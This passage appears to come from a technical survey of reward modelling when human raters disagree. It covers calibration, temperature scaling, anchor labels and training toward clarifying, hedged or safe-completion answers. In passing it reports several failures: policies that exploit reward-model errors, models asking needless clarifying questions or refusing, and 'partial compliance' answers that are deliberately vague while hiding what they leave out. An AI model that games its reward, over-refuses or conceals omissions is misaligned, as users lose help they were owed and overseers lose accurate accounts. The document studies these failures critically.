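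They first checked how strongly the ordinary models favored one response. Each cell below gives the result for combined labels, then for all labels. The Bradley-Terry columns show the average probability the models gave the favored response, and the last column shows the average gap between predicted scores.

| Type of pair | Bradley-Terry, MultiPref | Bradley-Terry, HelpSteer2 | Regression, HelpSteer2 |
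|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on a winner | 0.79 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 1.57 / 0.68 |
| Raters agree on a tie | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.34 |

The regression model trained on combined labels had an average gap of 1.22 on contested pairs, about midway between its gaps for agreed winners and agreed ties. The gap rose to 1.34 when each response had a rater who found it significantly better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary models treat contested pairs much like agreed ones, even when trained on all labels.

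They then asked each model to pick out the pairs with strong preferences on both sides. For an ordinary model, a smaller margin counted as a sign of disagreement. For the mean-and-variance models, they used:

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

A lower value means a pair is more likely to be contested. λ was tuned on 500 other pairs. For the classifier, disagreement was measured by the predicted probability of scores of 1 and 5. The table gives accuracy at predicting individual raters' preferences, then the AUROC for detecting disagreement, where 0.5 is chance.

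| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression, combined labels | n/a | n/a | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Regression, all labels | n/a | n/a | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
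| Mean and variance, with ties and strength | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier over ratings | n/a | n/a | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Training on every label is equivalent to training on soft labels, so it should have taught the Bradley-Terry model to give contested pairs smaller margins than agreed ones. Instead, it made the model less confident about everything. Average confidence fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed MultiPref pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on agreed ties. AUROC depends only on how the pairs rank against each other, so a general loss of confidence doesn't raise it. A small margin can also mean that annotators agreed on a tie rather than disagreed sharply.

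The "winners only" row shows Siththaranjan and colleagues' original method, which ignores ties and strength. The method detected some disagreement but was much worse at predicting preferences. Adding ties, strength and correlation restored the accuracy. Zhang and colleagues added all three together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

The gain over ordinary models is modest. The classifier's AUROC is 0.648. If its scores for contested and agreed pairs follow normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of agreed pairs would catch about 23% of contested ones. At that threshold, about 70% of the flags would be wrong in a dataset where 15% of pairs are strongly contested and the rest are agreed.

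The test sets are also small. If 11% of the 500 MultiPref test pairs are strongly contested, as in the full dataset, sampling error alone is about 0.04. The difference between the two mean-and-variance models on HelpSteer2 is much smaller than that. These scores might be good enough to choose which pairs to send back to human raters, but not to replace the raters' votes.

### Anchor labels

Many preference datasets contain no ratings of single responses. Fang and colleagues' main proposal in 2026 is to add two coarse labels to each response, recording whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If the bars are at τ_1 and τ_2, the share of raters who put a response above bar k is:

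q_k = Φ((μ − τ_k) / σ)

Two bars give two equations for the two unknowns. If z_k is the value for which Φ(z_k) = q_k, then:

σ = (τ_2 − τ_1) / (z_1 − z_2) and μ = τ_1 + σz_1

Using bars at 0 and 2 separates the first response in each pair from the earlier table, which a single bar at 0 couldn't do. The polarizing response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.8, so 64% of raters put it above the low bar and 36% above the high one. The close-call response has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.28, so 64% of raters also put it above the low bar, but almost nobody puts it above the high one.

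The training loss is the soft-label loss on the votes plus 0.1 times the error on these labels. Fang and colleagues derived the anchor labels from model scores instead of collecting them from people. They used scores from a strong reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, or from one of two DeepSeek-V4 judges, and set the bars at the 25th and 75th percentiles. The table gives RewardBench accuracy and then the Brier score, where lower is better.

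| Training data and model size | Soft-label Bradley-Terry | Mean and variance, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% / 0.264 | 48.1% / 0.264 | 67.0% / 0.216 | 58.6% / 0.241 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% / 0.203 | 78.3% / 0.178 | 82.9% / 0.151 | 83.1% / 0.158 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% / 0.204 | 68.7% / 0.219 | 74.9% / 0.200 | 72.7% / 0.198 |
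| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% / 0.130 | 88.2% / 0.119 | 88.0% / 0.129 | 87.6% / 0.132 |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4% / 0.169 | 78.7% / 0.168 | 82.7% / 0.147 | 83.8% / 0.141 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% / 0.239 | 70.6% / 0.236 | 71.7% / 0.210 | 70.3% / 0.223 |

Without anchors, the mean-and-variance model was about as good as Bradley-Terry overall. Anchors usually helped, most of all on MultiPref, and half of the anchor labels gave most of the benefit. Anchors made little difference to the 8B model trained on HelpSteer2. In the other experiments, anchored models were better at choosing the best of several responses, and policies trained with them maintained their scores. The policy trained with the unanchored model soon began exploiting the reward model's errors, as did the majority-label policy.

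It's less clear that a better estimate of the spread caused these gains. Skywork's model scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, so the anchors also pass on a stronger model's judgment of quality, which none of the baselines received. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same scores would have been a useful comparison.

In the real experiments, the anchors also carry no direct evidence about human disagreement, because each response got its two labels from one score by one AI system. The proof assumes that the labels come from the same distribution of opinion as the votes. That was true in Fang and colleagues' simulation, where the method recovered the true means and spreads. Labels from a single AI score can set a common scale, but a response that divides people may get the same label as one that everybody finds average. Anchors did weaken the strong correlation between predicted means and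 spreads, which is encouraging, but RewardBench can't show whether the spreads match how much raters actually disagree. A developer with a panel could ask each rater whether a response clears the two bars, which would come closer to what the proof requires.

### When raters form two camps

A normal distribution has a single peak, which is the wrong shape for some contested responses. If we fit one to A's grades of 6, 6, 5, 2 and 3, the most likely grade is 4, which nobody gave.

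Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, do not assume a shape for the reward distribution. Their model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a possible reward for the response. Repeating this many times produces a sample of rewards, which can have several peaks. When the samples were compared with repeated human annotations, they showed more distinct peaks as disagreement among the annotations grew.

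This flexibility doesn't solve the scale problem. When only preference pairs are available, Wang and colleagues give the winner and the loser artificial target rewards a fixed distance apart. If a type of response wins 60% of its comparisons, its predicted reward distribution will then tend to have one peak for winning and one for losing, however much raters care. They also train a version on ratings, which avoids this particular problem.

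A large variance doesn't prove that there are two camps either, since grades can simply be scattered. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an opposition index for small panels:

index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

The three shares are the fractions of raters who choose the low, middle and high parts of the scale. If we count grades 1 to 3 as low and 5 to 7 as high, Response A has an index of 0.8 and Response B has an index of 0. B's grades range from 4 to 7, but none are low.

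Zhang and Çöltekin then tested whether a model can predict disagreement from text alone, using ratings of offensive language, hate speech and toxicity. The correlation between predicted and actual variance was between 0.29 and 0.45. Predicting the variance directly worked about as well as predicting the full distribution of ratings. Zhang and Çöltekin used a small text encoder, and a larger model might do better. The models did worst on items with a high opposition index, and often underestimated the index. Underestimating it is the more harmful error for a developer, because a request that splits raters into two camps would look safer to optimize than it is.

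## Checking the reward model's confidence against the raters

A reward model can be calibrated without predicting a spread, and a developer can test its calibration before using the model to train a policy. The pet question has no correct answer, so the developer tests the model against votes left out of its training data.

### Why accuracy and the usual calibration score mislead

Suppose three reward models give Response A probabilities of 0.6, 0.68 and 0.95. All three favor A, as the majority of raters does, so all three have perfect accuracy on this pair. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) proves that rescaling rewards by a positive factor never changes which response ranks higher, so accuracy stays the same. When Li and colleagues rescaled an untrained AI judge's confidence, its predictions moved closer to the simulated raters' split, but its agreement with the majority stayed at 80.7%.

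The standard measure of confidence is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were correct:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. "Correct" usually means matching the majority label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that this definition penalizes models for predicting the vote shares accurately. A model that predicts 0.6 on every 60/40 pair always picks the majority's side, so its accuracy is 1, but its confidence is only 0.6, which gives an ECE of 0.4. The paper confirms the problem on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people per item judged whether one sentence implies another. Predicting the exact vote shares gave an ECE of 0.25, while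 RoBERTa, an ordinary classifier, scored better at 0.14 even though it got the majority label wrong on 26% of items.

Published calibration figures for reward models often have the same weakness. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 5.18% on RewardBench, and *WildReward* (2026) reports less than 3% on another benchmark, but both benchmarks have one accepted winner per pair. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) calculated ECE for reward models on RewardBench 2, where the model must find the best of four responses, but left out the "Ties" category because it didn't fit that format. Well-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was imperfect.

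### Scoring predictions against votes

Let q be the predicted probability of A, and let y be 1 if a rater chooses A and 0 if the rater chooses B. Three measures use the votes directly:

- As before, the Brier score is the average of (q − y)².
- Log loss is the average of −log q over votes for A and −log(1 − q) over votes for B.
- The distance to the rater distribution is |q − p|, where p is the share of the rater pool that prefers A. Baan and colleagues use a version of this for any number of options.

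The table applies them to the pet question, with the Brier score against the majority label for comparison.

| Prediction for A | Brier score against the majority label | Brier score against raters | Log loss against raters | Distance to the raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0 |
| 0.68 | 0.102 | 0.246 | 0.687 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.363 | 1.229 | 0.35 |

Scoring against the majority label reverses the order and gives the most overconfident model the best score. Log loss penalizes the prediction of 0.95 especially heavily, because 40% of raters choose the response the model gave a 5% chance. Even a perfect prediction doesn't score zero on either measure, so developers should compare models' scores on the same items instead of reading each score alone.

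The distance is the easiest of the three to interpret, but it needs a good estimate of p. If p is 0.6 and a single vote is used in its place, the average distance is 0.48 for a prediction of 0.6 and 0.41 for a prediction of 0.95, so the distance rewards overconfidence. With five votes, a perfect prediction is still 0.17 away from the observed share on average. This is a minor problem for Baan and colleagues, who had 100 votes per item. With small panels, the Brier score and log loss are safer because predicting the true share gets the best average score, even with one vote per item.

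### The held-out-rater test

A single average can hide errors that cancel out, such as too much confidence on contested pairs and too little on settled ones. A developer can look for these errors with two panels:

1. Keep a set of prompts and a set of raters out of training entirely.
2. Have one panel of these raters vote on each test pair, and group the pairs by how divided the panel was: 3–2, 4–1 or 5–0 in either direction.
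3. Have different held-out raters vote on the same pairs.
4. In each group, compare the reward model's average probability for the response it favors with the share of the new votes that went to that response.

A second panel is needed because the first panel's split only estimates the split in the full rater pool. Five raters drawn from a pool split 60/40 are unanimous about 9% of the time, so the 5–0 group will contain some contested pairs. Suppose the pool splits 60/40 on half the test pairs and 90/10 on the rest, and each model favors the side that most of the pool prefers. The majority-trained model below learned from the majority votes of five-person panels.

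| First panel's vote | First panel's share for the favored response | New raters' share | Calibrated model's prediction | Majority-trained model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 53% | 64% | 64% | 72% |
| 4–1 | 73% | 75% | 75% | 84% |
| 5–0 | 98% | 86% | 86% | 95% |

Measured against the new votes, the majority-trained model is 8 to 9 points overconfident in every group. Reusing the first panel's votes would make the calibrated model look 12 points underconfident on unanimous pairs and the majority-trained model look nearly right.

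The number of raters matters as well as the number of votes. With 400 votes from 400 people on 60/40 pairs, the standard error is about 2.4 points, small enough to distinguish 60% from 68%. If only ten people supply those votes and each always takes the same side, the standard error rises to about 15 points.

Testing on held-out raters also prevents the model from scoring well just because it learned the habits of people in its training data. For PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings from people in 75 countries, Raj kept 278 of 1,391 participants out of the reward model's training, and the model predicted their preferences with 64% accuracy. If a dataset doesn't record who voted, a developer can hide one vote per item instead, though the hidden votes may come from people whose other votes were used in training.

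### Rescaling the margins after training

A developer who finds overconfidence may be able to correct it without retraining. Temperature scaling, which *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of such corrections, describes as probably the most widely used method, divides every reward margin by one number, T:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid((r_A − r_B) / T)

The developer chooses the T that minimizes log loss on votes kept out of both training and the final test. A T above 1 lowers confidence. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the rescaled margin, but for preference pairs the constant should be zero, because the predicted probabilities of A being preferred to B and of B being preferred to A must add up to 1.

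This can work well on a model trained on majority labels. Halving the margins learned from five-person majorities gives predictions of 59% for pairs that raters split 60/40 and 91% for pairs they split 90/10. The policy benefits only if the developer also rescales the rewards used in training, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying beta by T.

### Fitting the temperature to votes or to majority labels

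Tao and colleagues tested whether the choice of labels for fitting T matters. They left trained classifiers unchanged, fitted corrections on one half of each dataset and tested them on the other half. Two of the four datasets, CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, have real human votes. They calculated ECE against raters instead of the majority label by drawing one rater's label for each item and averaging the results over 100 draws.

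| Labels used to fit the temperature | ECE on CIFAR-10H (ResNet-50) | ECE on ChaosNLI (RoBERTa-Large) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.97% | 27.79% |
| Majority labels | 4.29% | 10.55% |
| One random vote per item | 1.45% | 2.82% |
| All votes | 1.51% | 3.22% |
| Softened majority labels | 1.57% | 4.16% |

On CIFAR-10H, the best temperature was 2.03 for majority labels and 3.18 for all votes. A more flexible correction didn't help when it used majority labels. On ChaosNLI, choosing a separate temperature for each item gave an ECE of 11.36%, slightly worse than using a single temperature for all items.

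One vote per item was enough because the method estimates a single number from the whole dataset. In all eight combinations of dataset and classifier, the result was within 0.6 points of the result with every vote, though four of the eight used simulated dermatologists. About 250 images were enough on CIFAR-10H.

The method in the last row is for developers who have only majority labels. It softens them all by the same amount, based on the average probability the classifier gives to the other labels. This relies on that probability being close to the share of raters who chose those labels. For one skin-lesion classifier, the method produced a temperature of 3.98, compared with 2.68 when using the raters' votes, and ECE fell only from 17.0% to 15.5%.

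### How much retraining adds

Bisharat and colleagues compared rescaling with retraining on 9,553 Instagram comments. Five people had graded each comment as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying, and all five agreed on only 4.1% of them. Two classifiers differed only in whether they learned from majority labels or vote shares. Their F1 scores against the majority labels were close, at 0.685 for the one trained on majority labels and 0.696 for the one trained on vote shares. But their errors against the vote shares were 0.294 and 0.155 respectively, measured as the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed shares.

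The team then improved the majority-trained classifier in steps. Even a model that perfectly predicted how the whole rater pool would vote couldn't match five sampled votes exactly, so they estimated the lowest achievable error by simulation.

| Step | Error against vote shares | Part of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-trained classifier | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
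| 12-number correction fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| 12-number correction fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Training on vote shares, then the same correction | 0.137 | 70% |
| Estimated sampling noise | 0.069 | 100% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from rescaling, and retraining added little. The percentages are approximate because the simulation drew new votes from each comment's five original votes. A comment that was unanimous by chance appears to have no sampling noise, so the true floor is probably higher.

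The pattern held only partly on other datasets. Temperature scaling closed 63% of the gap on a dataset about irony and 27% on one about abuse, but fitting the larger correction to vote shares did no better on either. On the Instagram data, training on vote shares gave no clear benefit for the 487 comments that most raters labeled severe, so a developer who cares most about serious violations should check those separately.

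Bisharat and colleagues found the largest errors on unanimous comments and suggest that models trained on soft labels are too cautious there. But they used the same votes to group and score the comments, so even a perfect model would show some of this pattern. Training on vote shares still did better in a separate test that hid one vote per comment from training and calibration.

### What carries over to reward models

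Both studies used classifiers with fixed categories. Their choice of target should also apply to reward models, since a reward model's temperature is also a single number that can be estimated from individual votes. The 12-number correction doesn't apply, because it moves probability between particular categories, such as from "mild" to "moderate". If a correction of this form treats both responses in a preference pair alike, it reduces to temperature scaling.

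The benefit of fitting to votes may also differ for reward models. ResNet-50 was 97% accurate on CIFAR-10, so fitting to majority labels favored near-certain predictions. Reward models make far more errors on human preference data, so fitting to majority labels already lowers their confidence. Part of the correction would then reflect the model's errors rather than disagreement among raters. A temperature fitted to existing responses may also fail on the new ones a policy generates during training, so the developer should collect fresh votes on those.

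### One temperature for every pair

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the margins, so a contested pair with a larger margin than a settled one will keep the larger margin at any temperature. Suppose a reward model predicts 95% both for the pet question and for a haiku pair on which 99% of raters agree. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the best temperature is about 2.2, which lowers both predictions to 79.5%.

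ECE calculated from individual votes is now zero because the model's prediction matches the 79.5% of all votes that go to the favored response. But its confidence is about 20 points too high on the pet question and 20 points too low on the haiku pair. The held-out-rater test would reveal these errors, because the prediction would be about 80% in every group, while the share of new raters choosing the favored response would rise from 60% in the 3–2 group to 96% in the 5–0 group.

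This problem is realistic, since Zhang and colleagues found similar margins on contested and agreed pairs. Baan and colleagues saw a related effect when they rescaled RoBERTa. Its ECE against majority labels fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the raters fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. It made fewer very bad predictions but also fewer nearly perfect ones. In the Instagram study, the classifier's uncertainty was still nearly useless for finding contested comments after calibration.

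A developer could fit a separate temperature for each provision or type of request that has enough votes. This would distinguish the haiku rule from the harm provision, but not two requests under the same provision. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes a more thorough change, training several reward functions so that, for each pair, the share of functions that score A higher matches the share of raters who prefer A.

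### Expected errors for each labeling choice

The predictions below come from the calculations in earlier sections for many pairs like the pet question. They assume that training reaches its optimum without memorizing individual labels. Each pair has its own five-person panel, except where the table indicates single votes or a fixed panel.

| Labeling choice | Expected prediction for A | How the error shows |
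|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 68% | Too confident against new raters, but well calibrated against new majority labels |
| Majority vote from one fixed panel that favors A | Approaches 100% | Looks correct until raters from outside the panel vote |
| Vote shares as soft labels | 60% | Correct on average, though individual pairs can still be wrong |
| Single votes, all softened with a 10% flip rate | 58% | Slightly low on contested pairs and clearly low on settled ones, with 89% where 99% agree |
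| Majority label weighted by agreement | 75% | A larger gap than with an unweighted majority vote |
| Geometric averaging | 88% | A very large gap if training runs long enough |
| Robust DPO on single votes with a 30% flip rate | 75% | A gap that grows with the assumed flip rate |
| Unanimous votes only | 88% | A very large gap on contested pairs, which a test set filtered the same way would mostly omit |
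| Mean and variance fitted to votes | 60% | Correct vote shares, but possibly wrong spreads, which need checking against raters' grades |

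## Writing a third answer: clarify, hedge or present several views

Every method so far uses only the two existing responses to the pet question. A developer can also write a third response and train the policy toward it. A third response helps if raters object to something it could avoid, such as a guess at the user's meaning or a dangerous detail, but it doesn't settle what the specification should require.

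### Matching the answer to the cause

| Why raters disagree | Third answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The request leaves something out | Ask a clarifying question | Ask which year the user means when a table covers two |
| The facts are uncertain | Answer and state the uncertainty | Give the likeliest cause of a fault and say how likely it is |
| People hold conflicting values | Survey the main views | Set out the arguments for and against eating meat |
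| A full answer could help someone do harm | Answer in part, within safe limits | Outline how car thieves work without giving instructions |

The reasons and provisions that raters cited show which row applies. A clarifying question doesn't help when raters understand the request but disagree about values. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) tests requests with a false premise separately from requests with missing details, because the model should correct a false premise instead of asking a question.

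### A third response to the pet question

The pet raters disagree mainly about risk, so a partial answer fits best. Suppose Response C says that hurting a pet isn't acceptable, describes physical measures that cause no pain, such as holding a dog back by its lead, and explains how to reward good behavior. (This C replaces the second refusal that had the same letter in the section on soft labels.) The developer asks the original five raters to rank all three responses:

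| Rater | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | C, A, B |
| 2 | A, C, B |
| 3 | C, A, B |
| 4 | B, C, A |
| 5 | C, B, A |

C beats both A and B by 4–1, while A still beats B by 3–2. The developer adds two preference pairs, C over A and C over B, each with a soft label of 0.8. If the developer drops the old pair, A over B, the reward model learns a margin of 1.39 for C over both A and B. With beta = 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of C over A rise about a million-fold. If the developer keeps the old pair with its label of 0.6, the model predicts 78% for C over A, 82% for C over B and 58% for A over B, all within about two points of the actual vote shares.

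Reinforcement learning can't reward C if the policy never produces it, so the developer would normally fine-tune on examples of C first.

In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar procedure on conflicts between objectives rather than between raters. In BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions, the more helpful response was less harmless in 54% of pairs. The researchers trained one model per objective with DPO, then used mixtures of these models to write and revise new responses. They kept a new response only if the models' implied rewards ranked it above both originals on every objective. They then trained on preference pairs in which the new response was preferred to each original.

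The resulting policies offered better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness than those trained with the other DPO methods. Keeping the original conflicting pair in the data made the results worse, as did replacing the filter with random selection. The method didn't help on pairs without a conflict. The filter also let through some responses that compromised between the objectives instead of improving on all of them. When a separate reward model scored the new BeaverTails responses, they were more harmless than the originals but 0.4 points less helpful than the responses originally preferred for helpfulness.

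A compromise can also win pairwise votes when few raters rank it first. Suppose 45% of raters rank the responses A, C, B, another 45% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 10% put C first. C beats both A and B with 55% of the vote in each comparison, although 90% of raters prefer another response. This may be reasonable if both camps think C follows the specification. But if the first camp considers C evasive and the second considers it harmful, the developer would be training the model toward a response that almost all raters think is wrong.

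Pairwise votes can't distinguish these cases, so raters should also grade C by itself. A sensible rule is to train toward C only if most of the raters who chose A and most of those who chose B grade it as compliant. New raters should confirm that grade, since a developer who keeps rewriting C until the same five people accept it may only be learning their tastes.

### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

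Raters usually see a clarifying question next to a complete answer and can't tell what the question would have achieved. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, label the question by what happens next. They start with a factual question that several people have answered differently, and treat each answer as what one user wanted. A simulated user replies to the clarifying question, the model answers, and the question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted:

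score = (number of users who get their expected answer) / (number of users)

A direct answer that suits 60% of users scores 0.6. A clarifying question that leads to the right answer for 90% of them scores 0.9, so it is preferred. If the question also leads to the right answer for only 60%, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions. These comparisons become preference pairs for DPO.

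The table shows how well the model's answers match the set that users expected, measured by F1 on 1,960 test questions. The methods in the third and fourth rows train on the same candidate questions and differ only in how they rank them.

| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 21.4 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Always ask, fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
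| Always ask, questions ranked by an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, questions ranked by later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Choose whether to ask, ranked by later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Ranking clarifying questions by the answers they later led to beat the ordinary reward model by 4 to 6 points. However, always asking a clarifying question also helped on questions that people had marked as unambiguous. The simulated users knew the expected answer, and although the researchers removed replies that stated it outright, some of the remaining replies may have contained hints. Real users' replies might help less.

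The models that could choose whether to answer directly lost much of the gain. The Llama-2 version answered directly 44% of the time. On questions where a direct answer was appropriate and would have been correct, its choice was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for random choices that answered directly equally often. It was barely better than random at matching people's labels of which questions were ambiguous (53.7% against 52.1%).

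### Needless questions

A policy trained to ask clarifying questions may ask them too often. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) show the harm on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. Forcing an untrained 7B model to ask before every answer lowered its F1 from 0.312 to 0.177. When the prompt made asking optional, the model asked on 41.0% of clear questions but only 32.9% of ambiguous ones.

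Their reward has separate terms for when to ask and what to ask. The policy earns 0.3 for asking on an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for failing to ask. It also loses 0.3 for asking on a clear question, and gets no bonus for answering one directly. To reward useful questions, a frozen copy of the model measures how much the user's reply helps:

gain = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

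A reply that raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 60% has a gain of about 1.1. Asking "Could you provide more context?" tends to produce little gain because the user just repeats the request, whereas asking "Which period are you asking about?" gets the missing year.

After training, the 7B model asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous questions and 26.0% of clear ones, and its F1 was 0.795. Only about 16% of the dataset is ambiguous, so around 61% of the model's clarifying questions would have been about requests that were already clear. Without the terms for when to ask, the model asked on 3.6% of clear questions and 17.1% of ambiguous ones.

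The developer can therefore test for this failure by measuring how often the model asks questions when raters agree the request is clear. The grading scheme in *LHAW* (2026) also flags repeated questions, questions about information the user has already given, and cases where several questions bring little improvement. The developer can also give the model different replies to its question. If the final answer stays the same, the question was probably unnecessary.

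On the pet question, the model could ask whether the owner means holding the animal back or hitting it. That would help if raters had interpreted the request differently. But if the owner replies "hitting", the raters who disagreed about harm will still disagree.

### Partial answers and safe completions

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial answers using what it calls safe-completion training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier models learned to either comply or refuse, largely according to the user's apparent intent. For example, o3 gave full instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic material when the request sounded technical, but refused when a request for the same information sounded more suspicious. GPT-5 declined to give the technical details even when the request sounded technical, but it referred the user to safety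 standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

Training begins with examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe completion with only high-level guidance, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward:

r = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation has s = 0 and gets no reward, while a minor one loses only part of the reward. A response can have a high h if it does the task or offers useful alternatives.

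For the pet question, let h be 0.9 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.8 for C. All five raters agree that B and C are safe, but three give A a safety score of 1 and two give it 0. Averaging their scores gives A a reward of 0.54, B 0.5 and C 0.8, so C wins. With a single judge who shares the majority's view of harm, A's reward is 0.9 and A wins. The formula can favor a third answer, but the developer still has to decide whose safety scores to use.

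To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, the safe-completion version was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. Among safe responses to malicious requests, its helpfulness was more than one point higher on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and useful alternatives score 3.

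The human evaluation is more convincing, since the reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy. Three to five people compared the responses to each of 2,000 prompts:

| Result | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than its counterpart | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The first two models are the controlled pair. o3 and GPT-5 also differ in many other ways, so the difference between them can't be attributed entirely to safety training. Safe completions also made the remaining failures milder. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These averages don't show whether reviewers disagreed less about safe completions than about refusals.

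Some developers may prefer to keep a clear refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) preserves the boundary between answering and refusing, and adds explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals.

Partial answers can also become evasive. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated different ways of handling potentially harmful requests. They liked full answers best, even when told to imagine a malicious motive. Their next choice was partial compliance, which reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But the study defined partial compliance as a response that appears cooperative while being "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", with no statement that the model is withholding anything.

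A user may like an answer that leaves something out without saying so, because they don't notice the omission. Response C avoids this by stating that it won't recommend hurting the animal. A developer can check for hidden omissions by asking raters what the response left out and whether it made that clear. If raters who know the full answer spot a gap that other readers miss, the response is misleading even if people like it.

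### Matching stated uncertainty to disagreement

For questions of judgment, such as whether a joke is offensive, a model can say how divided people are likely to be. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained 8B models to give a label, a reason and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. Fine-tuning came first, with more weight on the reasons for contested items. The models then trained with GRPO on a reward for the quality of the reason plus a reward for confidence. With two labels, the confidence reward is:

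1 − |q − p|

Here q is the probability the model outputs for one label, and p is the share of the panel that chose that label. If 60% of the panel chose it, the reward is 0.65 for an output of 0.95 and 1 for an output of 0.6.

The table shows the average gap between stated probabilities and vote shares, in percentage points. "Added confidence" means fine-tuning on reasons and confidence scores as well as majority labels.

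| Model and task | Majority labels only | Added confidence | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, sarcasm | 21.6 | 15.8 | 14.6 |
| Qwen-3, sentiment | 24.6 | 15.6 | 14.7 |
| Qwen-3, offensiveness | 19.6 | 17.3 | 16.0 |
| Llama-3.1, sarcasm | 31.3 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1, sentiment | 18.8 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.1, offensiveness | 24.0 | 19.3 | 16.9 |

Accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. Most of the improvement in confidence came from the richer fine-tuning data, and the full method usually added only about a point. The panels had three to six raters, so part of the remaining gap is sampling noise.

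Absolute error also rewards predicting the median vote share rather than the average, which matters with small panels. On an item with a true 90/10 split, 59% of five-person panels vote unanimously for the majority label, so the median share is 1. A model that predicts 1 scores 0.90 on average, while one that correctly predicts 0.9 scores 0.88. Squared error, which other researchers used to train the judges described earlier, rewards predicting the average.

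This training is unsuitable for uncertain facts. If 40% of raters believe a false claim, matching the panel would teach the model to express 40% confidence in it. The model's confidence in a claim should match how often such claims turn out to be true, so the training needs checked answers instead of votes. When the model lacks the information it needs, it can decline to answer, as it was trained to do with the legal reward models described earlier.

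### Presenting several views

When raters disagree about values, the model can describe the main positions without choosing one. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to do this without a special prompt. Their data pairs social situations with five or more reference perspectives. A similarity model matches each perspective in the response to at most one reference, and the reward is roughly:

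R = 1.5 × (share of reference views covered) + 0.3 × (share of the response's views that are distinct) + a small bonus for format

The reward term for distinct views keeps the model from rewording the same point. Without it, responses kept getting longer during training, and about 10% of the views were repeats, compared with about 2% in the full version. Giving this term as much weight as coverage lowered the coverage score from 54.6 to 43.7 on situations with five reference views.

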